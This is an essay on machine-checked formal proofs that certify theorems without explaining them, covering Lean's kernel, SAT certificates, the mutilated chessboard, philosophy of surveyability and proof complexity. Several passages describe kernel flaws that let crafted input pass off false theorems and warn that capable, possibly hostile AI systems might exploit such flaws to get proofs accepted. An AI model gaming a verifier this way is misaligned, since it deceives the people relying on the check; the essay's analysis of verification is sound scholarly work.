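# Machine-checked proofs that certify without explaining

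## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves out

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step against fixed rules of logic. People write these proofs in programs called proof assistants, the best known of which are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Traditionally, users translated proofs that some mathematician already understood. AI systems now produce formal proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, so a computer can verify a proof that nobody can explain. Does such a proof help people understand why the theorem is true, and if not, what does it give them?

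What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves out matters to people who hope to make AI systems safe by proof. They would let a powerful system act only if it comes with a checkable proof that it meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must never do. Some expect these proofs to give people insight as well as assurance.

### How Lean checks a theorem

Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the project's textbook:

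```
theorem demo (r s : Prop) (hr : r) (hs : s) : r ∧ s ∧ r := by
  apply And.intro hr
  exact And.intro hs hr
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. It takes any two propositions r and s, a proof `hr` of r and a proof `hs` of s, and its conclusion is "r and s and r". Lean translates the statement into its core language and sets the conclusion as the goal.

The two lines after `by` are tactics, commands that tell a proof assistant to build part of a proof. `And.intro` is the rule that turns a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The first tactic applies this rule with `hr` as the first proof, which leaves the smaller goal "s and r". The second tactic proves that goal using `hs` and `hr`. In *Lean*, Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura (2026), compares the work to a computer game, with the goals as the board and the tactics as the moves.

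Running the tactics produces a further object, the proof term, which Lean will print on request:

```
fun r s hr hs => ⟨hr, hs, hr⟩
```

The term takes the two propositions and a proof of each, and returns the three proofs bundled together. In Lean's core language, a proposition is a type, like "whole number" or "piece of text" in a programming language, and a proof of the proposition is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the expression has the right type. Lean's *Tactics* also gives a longer script of five tactics for the same theorem, which produces exactly the same term. The term is shorter than the script in this toy case, but for serious theorems it is usually much longer, because a single tactic may run a search or a decision procedure and write out every step.

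The term goes to the kernel, the small trusted program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. The kernel never receives the script or the author's comments. According to *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to Lean's internals, the kernel represents names, expressions and declarations, substitutes one expression for another, works out types, carries out computations, and determines whether two expressions count as equal. It also checks definitions of new inductive types, such as the natural numbers.

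In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on. Lean's reference manual treats three as standard. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another permits choosing an element from any type that has one, and the third makes related objects equal once they are grouped by that relation. The list also exposes unfinished proofs. If an author fills a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, the extra axiom `sorryAx` appears in the list for every theorem that depends on that proof, even in other files.

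### Trusting a proof and not its author

This design separates finding a proof from checking it. Rocq's manual describes the same division, which specialists call the de Bruijn criterion. The software that searches for proofs can be complicated, but it must produce a term that a small checker can examine. According to Lean's manual, a faulty tactic does not endanger the system, because the kernel still has to check what the tactic produced. The same check applies if a language model guessed the proof. De Moura gives the example of an attempt to prove that 3 is odd. The proof must supply a number k with 3 = 2k + 1, and Lean rejects k = 2 no matter who proposes it. Outsiders can also write their own checkers, as several people have done.

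Proofs from strangers still need extra care because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it, including code that changes how Lean interprets the statement. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports the proof term, checks it with the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved matches the one in the trusted file. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator and its sandbox, and the person who wrote the statement.

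The kernel's code has had flaws. Lean's July 2026 release notes describe one, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that let a malicious program pass off any statement as a theorem, even under comparator. The September 2026 notes report three more ways to get a false theorem accepted, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. One of these also worked against nanoda, an external checker. The developers have fixed all four flaws. Each required deliberately constructed input, so they cast little doubt on ordinary libraries, but they matter for proofs by capable AI systems under pressure to get something accepted.

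### Valid, faithful, understood

If the kernel has no bugs, any proof term it accepts proves the formal statement from the given axioms. The kernel does not check statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means what people take the theorem to mean. A proof can also pass the check without anyone understanding why the theorem is true.

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, illustrate the problem of fidelity with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b, c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In the usual wording, the natural numbers start at 1, but in Lean they start at 0, so a word-for-word transcription is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system could then deliver a certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Everybody would notice this error, but few would notice one in a specialised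 field, such as a home-made definition that departs from the standard one, or a "for every" and a "there exists" in the wrong order. AI-written Lean proofs have already set off a dispute over what a formal statement means.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that a machine cannot check fidelity too. They credit the core of the argument to the philosopher James Fetzer, who made it about computer programs in 1988. A mechanical comparison needs two formal objects. To compare a formal statement S with an informal question Q, someone must first write Q formally, as S′, and then someone must ask whether S′ is faithful to Q. The regress stops only when a person judges that a formal text has a particular informal meaning.

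This is a good argument that fidelity cannot be formally guaranteed. It is a weaker argument that the judge must be human, because a language model can also read both texts and make an informal judgement. Formal proof can still help with part of the task. For example, proving that the formal statement gives the right answer in familiar cases would have exposed the problem with zero in Fermat's equation.

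Understanding differs from validity and fidelity, and also from importance, which Kallel and El Louadi place third after those two. A theorem can be important even if nobody sees why it holds. Klowden and Tao, drawing on the mathematician William Thurston, say that a proof that gives insight shows the reader how the assumptions lead to the conclusion, and gives a sense of which parts are crucial and which are routine. The reader can then guess where else the argument will work, and whether a sign error would invalidate it or do only minor damage. Logic and set theory provide no way to record any of this. Klowden and Tao therefore expect that AI systems trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader little.

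Understanding and fidelity are linked in practice. Kallel and El Louadi observe that a person who followed a proof line by line also checked that the statement made sense, because following the argument requires knowing what the objects are. When the kernel checks each line instead, nobody checks that the statement makes sense unless they set out to do so.

### A chessboard with two corners missing

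A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares, and 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, cannot cover them. The philosopher Max Black posed this as a puzzle in 1946, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made it a challenge for proof-finding programs in *A tough nut for proof procedures* (1964).

A computer can establish this by search. In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, Heule, Kiesl and Biere translate the puzzle for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any choice of values satisfies a formula of true-or-false variables. Each position where a domino could lie gets a variable, which makes 108 variables on the standard board. The formula is made up of clauses, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. A square away from the edge can be covered by a domino in any of four positions, so one clause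 requires at least one of the four to be used, and six more rule out each pair. Applying the same rules to every square gives 344 clauses.

The solver places dominoes until it reaches a dead end. It then identifies which placements caused the dead end and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. In an example from Heule and colleagues, a dead end with 30 dominoes on the board leads to a clause that excludes a pattern of only 14. The search ends when the solver derives the empty clause, which cannot be satisfied because it contains no alternatives.

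Solvers have bugs as well. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) recall in *Apply All, Prove Once* that early developers found errors in their programs long after release, because an "unsatisfiable" result came with hardly any evidence. Modern solvers write out their clauses as a certificate, which a simple program can use to confirm the answer without repeating the search. To test a typical clause, the checker assumes it is false and works out what must follow. For example, if no domino lies flat in a surviving corner, one must stand upright there, so no other domino can cover the next square along that edge, and so on. If two of these forced facts contradict each other, the clause follows from the earlier clauses.

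Someone who has run this check knows that no arrangement works on this board with these two squares removed. If they remove a different pair of squares, they must run the solver again.

Every domino covers one white square and one black square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. This argument takes a few seconds to grasp, and it also proves the impossibility when any two squares of the same colour are removed from any square board with an even side. If the missing squares have different colours, the argument no longer rules out a covering, and the mathematician Ralph Gomory proved that one always exists.

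A formal proof can contain this idea. Lawrence Paulson's *A Simple Formalization and Proof for the Mutilated Chess Board* carries out the colouring argument in Isabelle, in a script of under 120 lines. Paulson numbers the rows and columns, calls a square white when its row and column numbers have an even sum, and proves that if dominoes can tile a region, they cannot tile what remains after any two white squares are removed. The chessboard result follows as a special case of a result for all boards with even sides. The formalization also exposed an assumption that informal accounts usually skip, which is that the board must be finite. On an infinite board, one can remove a single black square and still tile everything else. Some of the work was tedious, including a couple of hours spent getting Isabelle to prove that a domino has one square of each colour.

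A search certificate and Paulson's script both pass their checkers, and passing means the same thing for each. The SAT formula doesn't include the colours, so a solver would have to introduce them. Without such an idea, the search scales badly. Proofs in resolution, the basic reasoning method of most SAT solvers, grow exponentially with the size of the board, and in the 2018 solver competition no program finished the 19×19 or the 20×20 board within 5,000 seconds.

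Heule and colleagues found a way round this by reading machine-made proofs, where they noticed some unusually short clauses from an experimental solver. Two flat dominoes, one above the other, fill the same block as two upright dominoes side by side, so forbidding the flat pair never makes a solvable board unsolvable. With this ban and a similar one, they produced a proof for the 50×50 board in about a second, though it runs to 18.8 million added clauses in the standard certificate format. They conclude that computers should look for short arguments of their own instead of imitating ours, and that people can learn from the results. The domino swap is easy to understand, but it only reduces the number of cases, and a solver still has to refute the rest for each size of board.

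McCarthy's challenge also led to a contest among people for the least creative proof, one that brings in no outside idea such as colour. *A tough nut for proof procedures* records an entry by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. The diagonal next to a missing corner has two squares. Each needs a domino that extends into the next diagonal, which has three squares, so one square is left there. That square needs a domino that extends into the diagonal of four. The number of dominoes crossing from each diagonal to the next runs 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3. Three dominoes therefore reach the long diagonal of eight squares from each side, leaving two squares uncovered. Anyone can verify this with a pencil and still wonder why exactly two are left. Colour explains why, because neighbouring diagonals have opposite colours and Minsky was therefore comparing the numbers of white and black squares, one diagonal at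 a time.

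## Philosophical arguments about unreadable proofs and about explanation

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand cases and had a computer go through them, because no person could. Philosophers soon disagreed about whether anyone knew the theorem in the way people know that there are infinitely many primes. The same doubt applies to any machine-checked proof that nobody can read. The problem of what makes a proof explain its theorem is separate, and arises even for one-sentence proofs.

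### The four colour proof as an experiment

A proof is surveyable if a person can read it through and follow it as a whole. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof of the four colour theorem is not surveyable, and that this changes what kind of knowledge it gives. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Traditionally, proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalisable. The four colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but nobody could work through the computer's calculations in a lifetime. People accept the result because they trust the computer, and that trust depends on empirical facts about machines and programs. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem a posteriori, meaning partly from experience, whereas philosophers had commonly held that people know theorems a priori, by reasoning alone.

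Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking every step. Secco and Pereira clarify the term with a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Appel and Haken could see why their cases were enough, so their proof lacked only local surveyability. A proof that a machine found and checked may lack both kinds.

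Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that if a good mathematician writes a proof that most readers can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is a computer's proof if the computer uses the ordinary methods. On this view, a worry about mistakes concerns whether the proof is correct. Teller seems right about the word "proof", but his point doesn't refute Tymoczko's claim about knowledge. The logician Dag Prawitz later accepted that claim, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a mathematician's.

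Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that computation relies on experience but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies 50 by 101 on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly. Edward Swart stressed that all proofs by cases reduce a theorem to a list of cases, show that the list is complete, and check each case, whether the list is short enough to check mentally or long enough to need a computer. Swart also proposed a status halfway between conjecture and theorem, as Big Think recounts. Appel answered that a worried reader could write a new program and rerun the calculation. This is a sensible answer, but scientists treat a doubtful experiment the same way, so it partly supports Tymoczko's view.

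Tyler Burge gave a deeper argument in his 1998 reply, which *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) defends and extends. Suppose a mathematician halfway through a proof uses a lemma she remembers proving that morning. She relies on her memory, but she does not argue "my memory is reliable, so the lemma is true". If that were part of her proof, papers would have to include premises about their authors' memories. Burge holds that people may trust memory when they reason unless they have some reason to doubt it, and that the conclusion still rests on the remembered reasoning. Appel and Haken's program had the same standing as memory, because it carried out their own reasoning by steps they understood.

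Burge doesn't extend this to a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of being right gives people only inductive grounds for believing what the genius announces next. Duede and Davey think language models are in the same position, since nobody can say what procedure a trained model follows. They propose having the model write its proof in a formal language and running a checker whose every step people understand, so that someone could in principle say "it is now checking inference 15,435". Like Appel and Haken with their program, the checker's users then gain a priori knowledge of the theorem, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and came from a system that nobody understands.

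The default trust lasts only while nobody has a reason to doubt the checker. The flaws found in Lean's kernel in 2026 were such a reason, at least for proofs from a source that might exploit them. Efforts to restore confidence rely on repairs, tests and independent checkers, which provide evidence from experience. So Burge's argument works better for an ordinary library than for a proof by a capable and possibly hostile system.

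Tymoczko and his critics nearly all accepted that people know the four colour theorem, but they disagreed about how to classify that knowledge. Most of them would agree that someone can know a theorem through a proof that nobody has read.

### Trust that comes from readers

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) wrote *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* against program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software meets its specification. In their view, a theorem becomes believable through a social process. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues at a blackboard, reconsiders it if they are unconvinced, and otherwise writes it up for referees. Readers then restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a law of number theory, and by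 1979 there were more than fifty. They argued that program verifications get no such treatment because nobody can bear to read them.

They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the code was formally correct, but not how it would behave outside its working limits. They then predicted, wrongly, that the message would never appear for real software. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, cite two formally verified systems that people use, the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel.

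One of their own stories also weakens their argument. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs. Each group had good reason to look for a mistake in the other's proof, but neither found one. Opinion shifted toward the American result only when a third group obtained it too. If both groups had been able to write formal proofs, a sound kernel would have rejected at least one of them.

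Kallel and El Louadi think the central claim survives, because trust comes from readers and an unreadable proof has none. This seems too strong. People can read a theorem's statement, test its consequences and use it in further work without reading its proof, so the theorem can go through much of the social process, but the proof's ideas can do so only if people can read the proof. De Millo and colleagues mention forcing, a technique Paul Cohen introduced in set theory in the 1960s. Hardly anyone understood it at first, but other mathematicians reinterpreted it in algebraic terms, generalised it and linked it to familiar logic, until graduate students learned it routinely. If Cohen had released only a certificate that the theorem was true, other mathematicians would have had no technique to work on.

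Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) identified a different limit. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, and no deduction guarantees that the process will follow the algorithm. An angry letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that people who verify programs had never promised an absolute guarantee. That is a fair defence of the practice, but it doesn't refute Fetzer's distinction. The distinction also applies to proof checkers, since a kernel is a program running on a chip. Even if someone proves that the checking algorithm accepts only valid proofs, they still have to trust that the computer ran it correctly. This limit is close to the one Tymoczko had noticed in the four colour proof.

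### Keeping the word "proof" for what people can share

An AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, revived the argument in November 2026. The next month De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argued that a proof should ideally be something people can share and understand. They observe that for most of history nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, and other mathematicians could then take up those ideas. A proof that people can understand also gives them a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle each of them can check it alone.

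The best reply comes from Duede himself, since he and Davey had argued two years earlier that a transparent checker can give people a priori knowledge of a theorem whose proof no human can read. If so, people can be justified in believing a theorem without understanding its proof. A formal proof is also shareable, in the sense that anyone with the file can run a checker without trusting whoever produced it. De Toffoli and Duede can still say that such a proof leaves out what mathematicians most value. But then they are recommending how to use the word "proof", and Teller's distinction between a proof and somebody's ability to follow it applies to that recommendation.

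Their position is stronger when it concerns particular proofs. Suppose mathematicians already trust a clumsy proof of a theorem and want to know whether a new, elegant one works. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, point out that a formal proof of the theorem answers this question only if it follows the elegant argument step by step. They give a botched version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to N, and add 1. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so the result is prime. The last step does not follow, since for N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean has correct proofs of Euclid's theorem, but none of them repairs this argument. Similarly, if an AI system releases an English explanation with a Lean proof, Lean's kernel checks only the proof.

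Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematical practice. The history of the four colour theorem supports the claim that it is not necessary. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Yet Appel and Haken's proof has the same general structure as Kempe's, with more than a thousand cases where Kempe thought four were enough.

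Yu and Jia would require every proof to have a simplified version that fits a given reader's time and tolerance for lost detail. They concede that some proofs may have no such version, and a rule about how to store proofs can't create one. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, ranks proofs by how much of them a human mind has followed, and places the real break at the point where nobody understands why the theorem is true, not at the use of a computer. By this measure the four colour theorem was a mild case, since people devised the strategy and the machine did the tedious part. Haken told a congress in Helsinki that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages.

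### A one-sentence proof that mystifies its readers

A proof can also be short, readable and baffling. In 1990 Don Zagier proved in one sentence that every prime which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares, as 13 = 9 + 4. The proof concerns the triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz equals the prime p. For p = 13 there are three of them: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule for turning each triple into a triple:

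- if x < y − z, it becomes (x + 2z, z, y − x − z);
- if y − z < x < 2y, it becomes (2y − x, y, x − y + z);
- if x > 2y, it becomes (x − 2y, x − y + z, y).

Applying the rule twice returns each triple to itself, so the rule pairs up all the triples except any it leaves unchanged. It leaves exactly one unchanged, which for 13 is (1, 1, 3), so the number of triples is odd. A simpler rule swaps y and z. It also pairs up triples, but an odd number of them can't all have partners, so the swap leaves at least one unchanged. In that triple y = z, so p = x² + (2y)². For 13 the triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 9 + 4.

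School algebra is enough to check all this. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, use the proof to distinguish verifying from understanding, and note that many mathematicians verify it easily but struggle to understand it. They quote Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most readers want to know why the steps come in this order rather than another, and that until they do, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". In this proof, the three-part rule is the part that seems arbitrary.

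Alexander Spivak later found a helpful picture, a square of side x with four y by z rectangles attached like the sails of a windmill. Its total area is x² + 4yz. Most such outlines can be cut into a square and four rectangles in a second way, and Zagier's rule switches between the two. The picture lets readers see where the rule comes from without changing the logical steps.

### Two proofs of one sum

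Philosophers have tried to define what separates an explanatory proof from one that only establishes its theorem. Their accounts are easiest to compare on a small example, such as the theorem that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2.

One proof uses induction. The formula holds for n = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it holds for some n, then adding the next number gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which simplifies to (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, the formula for n + 1. So it holds for every n.

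The other proof writes the sum forwards and backwards:

```
1   +   2    +  ...  +  (n−1)  +  n
n   + (n−1)  +  ...  +    2    +  1
```

Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together total n(n + 1), and one row totals half of that.

Most people find the second proof more illuminating. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends visibly on a characterizing property, one that distinguishes an object in the theorem from others of its family. If we substitute the property of a related object, the same proof should yield a related theorem. In the forwards-and-backwards proof, the property is that pairs of numbers equally far from the two ends have the same sum. In 3, 7, 11, 15, each such pair sums to 18, so the same proof gives 4 × 18/2 = 36. The inductive proof relies on a property of the natural numbers as a whole, which the theorem doesn't single out.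 Induction also works for 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 and its continuations, but someone has to supply the new formula first.

Philip Kitcher held that explanation comes from unification. People explain more when they can derive many results from a few stringent patterns of argument, meaning patterns that tightly restrict what counts as an instance. The sum is a difficult case for this account because induction also proves the formulas for sums of squares, sums of cubes and much else, so it seems to unify more than writing a row backwards does. A defender can answer that "use induction" is not a very stringent pattern, since each theorem needs its own algebra, but then the verdict depends on how one counts and grades patterns. Machine proofs add to the difficulty, because "translate the problem into clauses and let a SAT solver refute them" is one pattern that covers an enormous range of finite problems,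 and few people would call its output explanatory.

Marc Lange argued in 2014 that a proof explains a result if it derives a striking feature of the result from a similar feature of the set-up. For example, the sum of the numbers from 1 to n is the same as if every number equalled the midpoint between 1 and n. The set-up has a similar symmetry, since the numbers are evenly balanced around that midpoint. Adding the row to itself written backwards uses this symmetry, whereas induction keeps adding numbers at one end. Lange accepts that if nobody finds anything striking about a result, there may be nothing for a proof to explain.

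Lange had argued separately, in 2009, that inductive proofs generally do not explain. If they did, a proof that starts at n = 1 and works upwards would show that the case n = 1 helps to explain the case n = 5. But an equally good proof starts at n = 5 and works both up and down, and it would show that the case n = 5 helps to explain the case n = 1. Two facts can't explain each other, and neither starting point looks privileged. The argument is neat, though someone who finds it natural to start at 1 will deny that the two starting points are on a par.

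All three philosophers favour the second proof, or can be interpreted as favouring it, each for a different reason. None offers a test that a program could run on a proof term. Steiner's account comes closest, since a program could try to replay a proof on related objects, but someone would still have to specify which objects are related and which property matters.

### Understanding as something people can do

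In 2008, Jeremy Avigad suggested the more practical approach of asking what people can do once they understand a proof, instead of looking for a special feature in the proof. Boston Review contrasts this view, that understanding consists of abilities, with that of Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris, who hold that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. Someone who has the plan of the sum proof knows that the proof reverses the row to make all the terms equal.

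Most of Avigad's abilities can be turned into questions. Here are seven of them, applied to the forwards-and-backwards proof.

| Ability | A question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Give an outline | What is the idea, in one sentence without symbols? |
| Separate the key step from the routine | Which step would a newcomer be least likely to find? |
| Explain why a step is natural | Why would anyone write the sum backwards? |
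| Say where an assumption matters | What goes wrong with 1 + 2 + 4 + 8? |
| Generalise | What is 3 + 7 + 11 + … + 39? |
| Put the proof in other terms | How would you show it with rows of dots? |
| Answer a challenge | If n is odd, doesn't the middle number lack a partner? |

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, told Fortune (2026) that a related test is whether someone could regenerate the result from its idea. Without calculating, he rejects the claim that 131 × 137 is four million, because the product of two odd numbers is never even.

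The list has some advantages over a definition. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, because a reader can have some of the abilities without the others. A proof assistant can help with a few of them. Someone who deletes an assumption from a formal theorem and reruns the proof will see where the proof breaks, and so where it used the assumption, but not whether the theorem is false without the assumption or merely needs another proof. The list also leaves open who must have the abilities. Gupta and Pruthi, who apply three of them to proofs, are careful not to claim that AI models lack understanding. A model might answer every question in the table about a proof that no person has read, and people could then learn from its answers.

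### What mathematicians want, and whether explanation is real

The mathematician William Thurston thought that mathematicians' purpose was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was one way to do this. In the 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, Thurston said that the controversy over the four colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

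Thurston's main evidence came from his own career. As a young mathematician he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. The proofs were correct, but the papers assumed a background and a way of thinking that few readers shared. Others began to leave the field, partly because they heard that he was solving its remaining problems and partly because they couldn't easily learn his methods. When he later turned to three-dimensional spaces, he gave priority to explaining his ideas and building a community that could use them, and the subject flourished. This is one person's account of two fields that also differed in other ways. Still, it describes how correct results can leave other people with less to do, and the same could happen with results produced by a machine.

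The mathematician Emily Riehl similarly argued on Science Friday that an oracle reporting which theorems are true would not satisfy mathematicians, who also want a proof to explain something.

Explanation may not be a property of proofs. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that a proof explains only relative to the question someone brings to it. They pointed to the standard proof of the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero. The proof seems to leave nothing unexplained, yet it fits Steiner's account badly. Mark Zelcer went further in 2013 and denied that mathematics contains explanations of the kind found in science. Zagier's proof gives the sceptics some support, because the same steps baffle one reader and make sense to another who has seen the windmills. The difference therefore can't lie in the steps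 alone.

The sceptics can also account for new proofs of known theorems without appealing to a further quality called explanatoriness. A new proof may be shorter or more general, or may make everyone more confident in the theorem, as De Millo and colleagues said of the many proofs of quadratic reciprocity. But the objection that explanatoriness is relative to readers is weaker than it may seem. Whether a text is easy to read also depends on the reader, and teachers still make useful judgements about it because readers with similar training tend to agree.

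Philosophical argument can show that a correct proof does not guarantee understanding, since one example like Zagier's proof is enough. It can also make a good case that people may know a theorem through a proof that nobody has read. It cannot show how much trained readers agree about which proofs explain, or how often they could understand a machine's proof if they tried. On the ability view, the second could at least be measured by giving people the proof and asking them the questions.

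## What logic and complexity theory prove about checking without understanding

Understanding has no mathematical definition, but mathematicians can measure how long a proof is and what it enables its reader to compute. Several theorems about these properties show how little a person may gain from checking a correct proof.

### Pigeons and holes

If n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, at least two must share a hole, which is easy to see by counting. But in *The intractability of resolution* (1985), Haken proved that the shortest proof of this by resolution, the rule most SAT solvers rely on, grows exponentially with n.

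Resolution combines a clause containing a variable x with a clause containing "not x". For example, it derives "a or b" from "a or x" and "b or not x". A resolution proof applies this rule until it reaches the empty clause. In *Lecture 20*, Nordström and de Rezende (2023) state the pigeon problem using one variable for each pigeon and hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. Each pigeon has a clause requiring it to be in some hole, and for each hole, every pair of pigeons has a clause forbidding them to share it. Eleven pigeons and ten holes require 110 variables and 561 clauses.

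Haken proved that, for some constant δ > 0 and all large enough n, every resolution proof that these clauses contradict one another has at least 2^(δn) steps. The size of the formula grows only like n³.

Nordström and de Rezende explain the result with a game devised by Pavel Pudlák. A defendant claims to have housed all the pigeons, and a forgetful prosecutor asks questions such as "Is pigeon 3 in hole 7?" The prosecutor keeps notes of the answers, may erase them, and wins once they contain an open contradiction, either two pigeons in one hole or a pigeon excluded from every hole. The prosecutor follows an instruction book with one page for every set of notes that could arise. Reading a resolution proof backwards from the empty clause gives such a book, with at most two pages per clause. So if every winning book is huge, every resolution proof is too.

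Before the game, the defendant secretly assigns a quarter of the pigeons to random holes and answers accordingly. About any other pigeon, the defendant says "no" until the notes exclude half the holes, and then secretly picks a free hole for it. To win, the prosecutor must at some point hold notes that, for each of at least n/4 pigeons, either place the pigeon or exclude at least half its holes. About a quarter of those pigeons will usually be among the ones assigned at random, and each has less than a two-thirds chance of matching the page. A single page therefore fits only an exponentially small share of the possible assignments, and the book needs exponentially many pages to cover them all.

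This theorem describes how proof length grows with the number of holes. For 100 holes, the lower bound from this version of the argument is less than four pages. A long proof can also be understandable. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* notes that there is a trivial resolution proof of roughly 2ⁿ steps, so Haken's bound is close to the best possible. One such proof goes through every set of holes, showing that the set can't fit one more pigeon than it has holes. A person can understand this pattern without reading every step.

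Haken also pointed out that the proofs shrink to a length polynomial in n if the prover may define new variables. Stephen Cook had found such a proof in 1976. He removed the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was in that hole, he moved it to the hole the removed pigeon had left. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and the new variables record which pigeon is in which hole. Repeating the step leads to two pigeons in one hole. According to Bryant and colleagues, the standard certificate format for SAT solvers allows new variables of this kind. Short certificates therefore exist, but a solver that reasons only by resolution can't produce them.

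The chessboard with two corners missing poses the same counting problem, since 32 squares of one colour must be paired with 30 of the other. Dantchev and Riis (2001), in *Planar tautologies hard for resolution*, proved that resolution needs at least 2^(δn) steps for a 2n × 2n board, again for some constant δ > 0 and large enough n. This settled a conjecture McCarthy made in 1964.

Heule and colleagues observe that one can build the colours into the formula by keeping only some of its clauses. The clauses kept for the 32 squares of one colour require at least one domino on each, and those kept for the 30 squares of the other colour allow at most one. Resolution still needs exponentially many steps, because removing clauses can't make its proofs shorter. The human idea takes one line, but only in a language that can express sums, so the problem is easy for a system that adds inequalities. Adding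 the rules for the 32 squares shows that there are at least 32 dominoes, and adding the rules for the 30 shows that there are at most 30.

Some richer languages don't shorten the proofs either. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) covers a system whose lines can also state whether the number of true variables in a set is odd or even. In that system, the pigeon problem with holes numbered in binary still needs exponentially long proofs. A formal proof confirms the exact constants in the bound.

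### How much a lemma saves

Mathematicians avoid long proofs mainly by using lemmas. Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. If A follows from some assumptions, and C follows from A together with other assumptions, then the cut rule lets one conclude C from the two sets of assumptions alone. In Lean, the tactic `have` introduces a cut.

Suppose someone can reach rung 0 of a ladder, and from any rung they can reach the next. Without lemmas, a proof that they can reach rung 1,024 must apply the climbing rule 1,024 times, once for each rung below it. If the proof never applied the rule at rung 700, it would also work for a ladder with no way up from rung 700, where its conclusion would be false.

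With lemmas, the proof is short:

- Lemma 1: from any rung x, one can reach x + 2. (Apply the climbing rule twice.)
- Lemma 2: from any rung x, one can reach x + 4. (Apply Lemma 1 twice.)
- Continue in the same way up to Lemma 10: from any rung x, one can reach x + 1,024.

Each of the ten lemmas takes two steps, and applying Lemma 10 to rung 0 takes one more, for a total of 21. Reaching rung 2ⁿ takes 2n + 1 steps with lemmas and 2ⁿ without. For n = 30, that is 61 steps compared with more than a billion. The argument about rung 700 doesn't apply to the lemmas because they use the climbing rule on an arbitrary rung x, which covers every rung at once.

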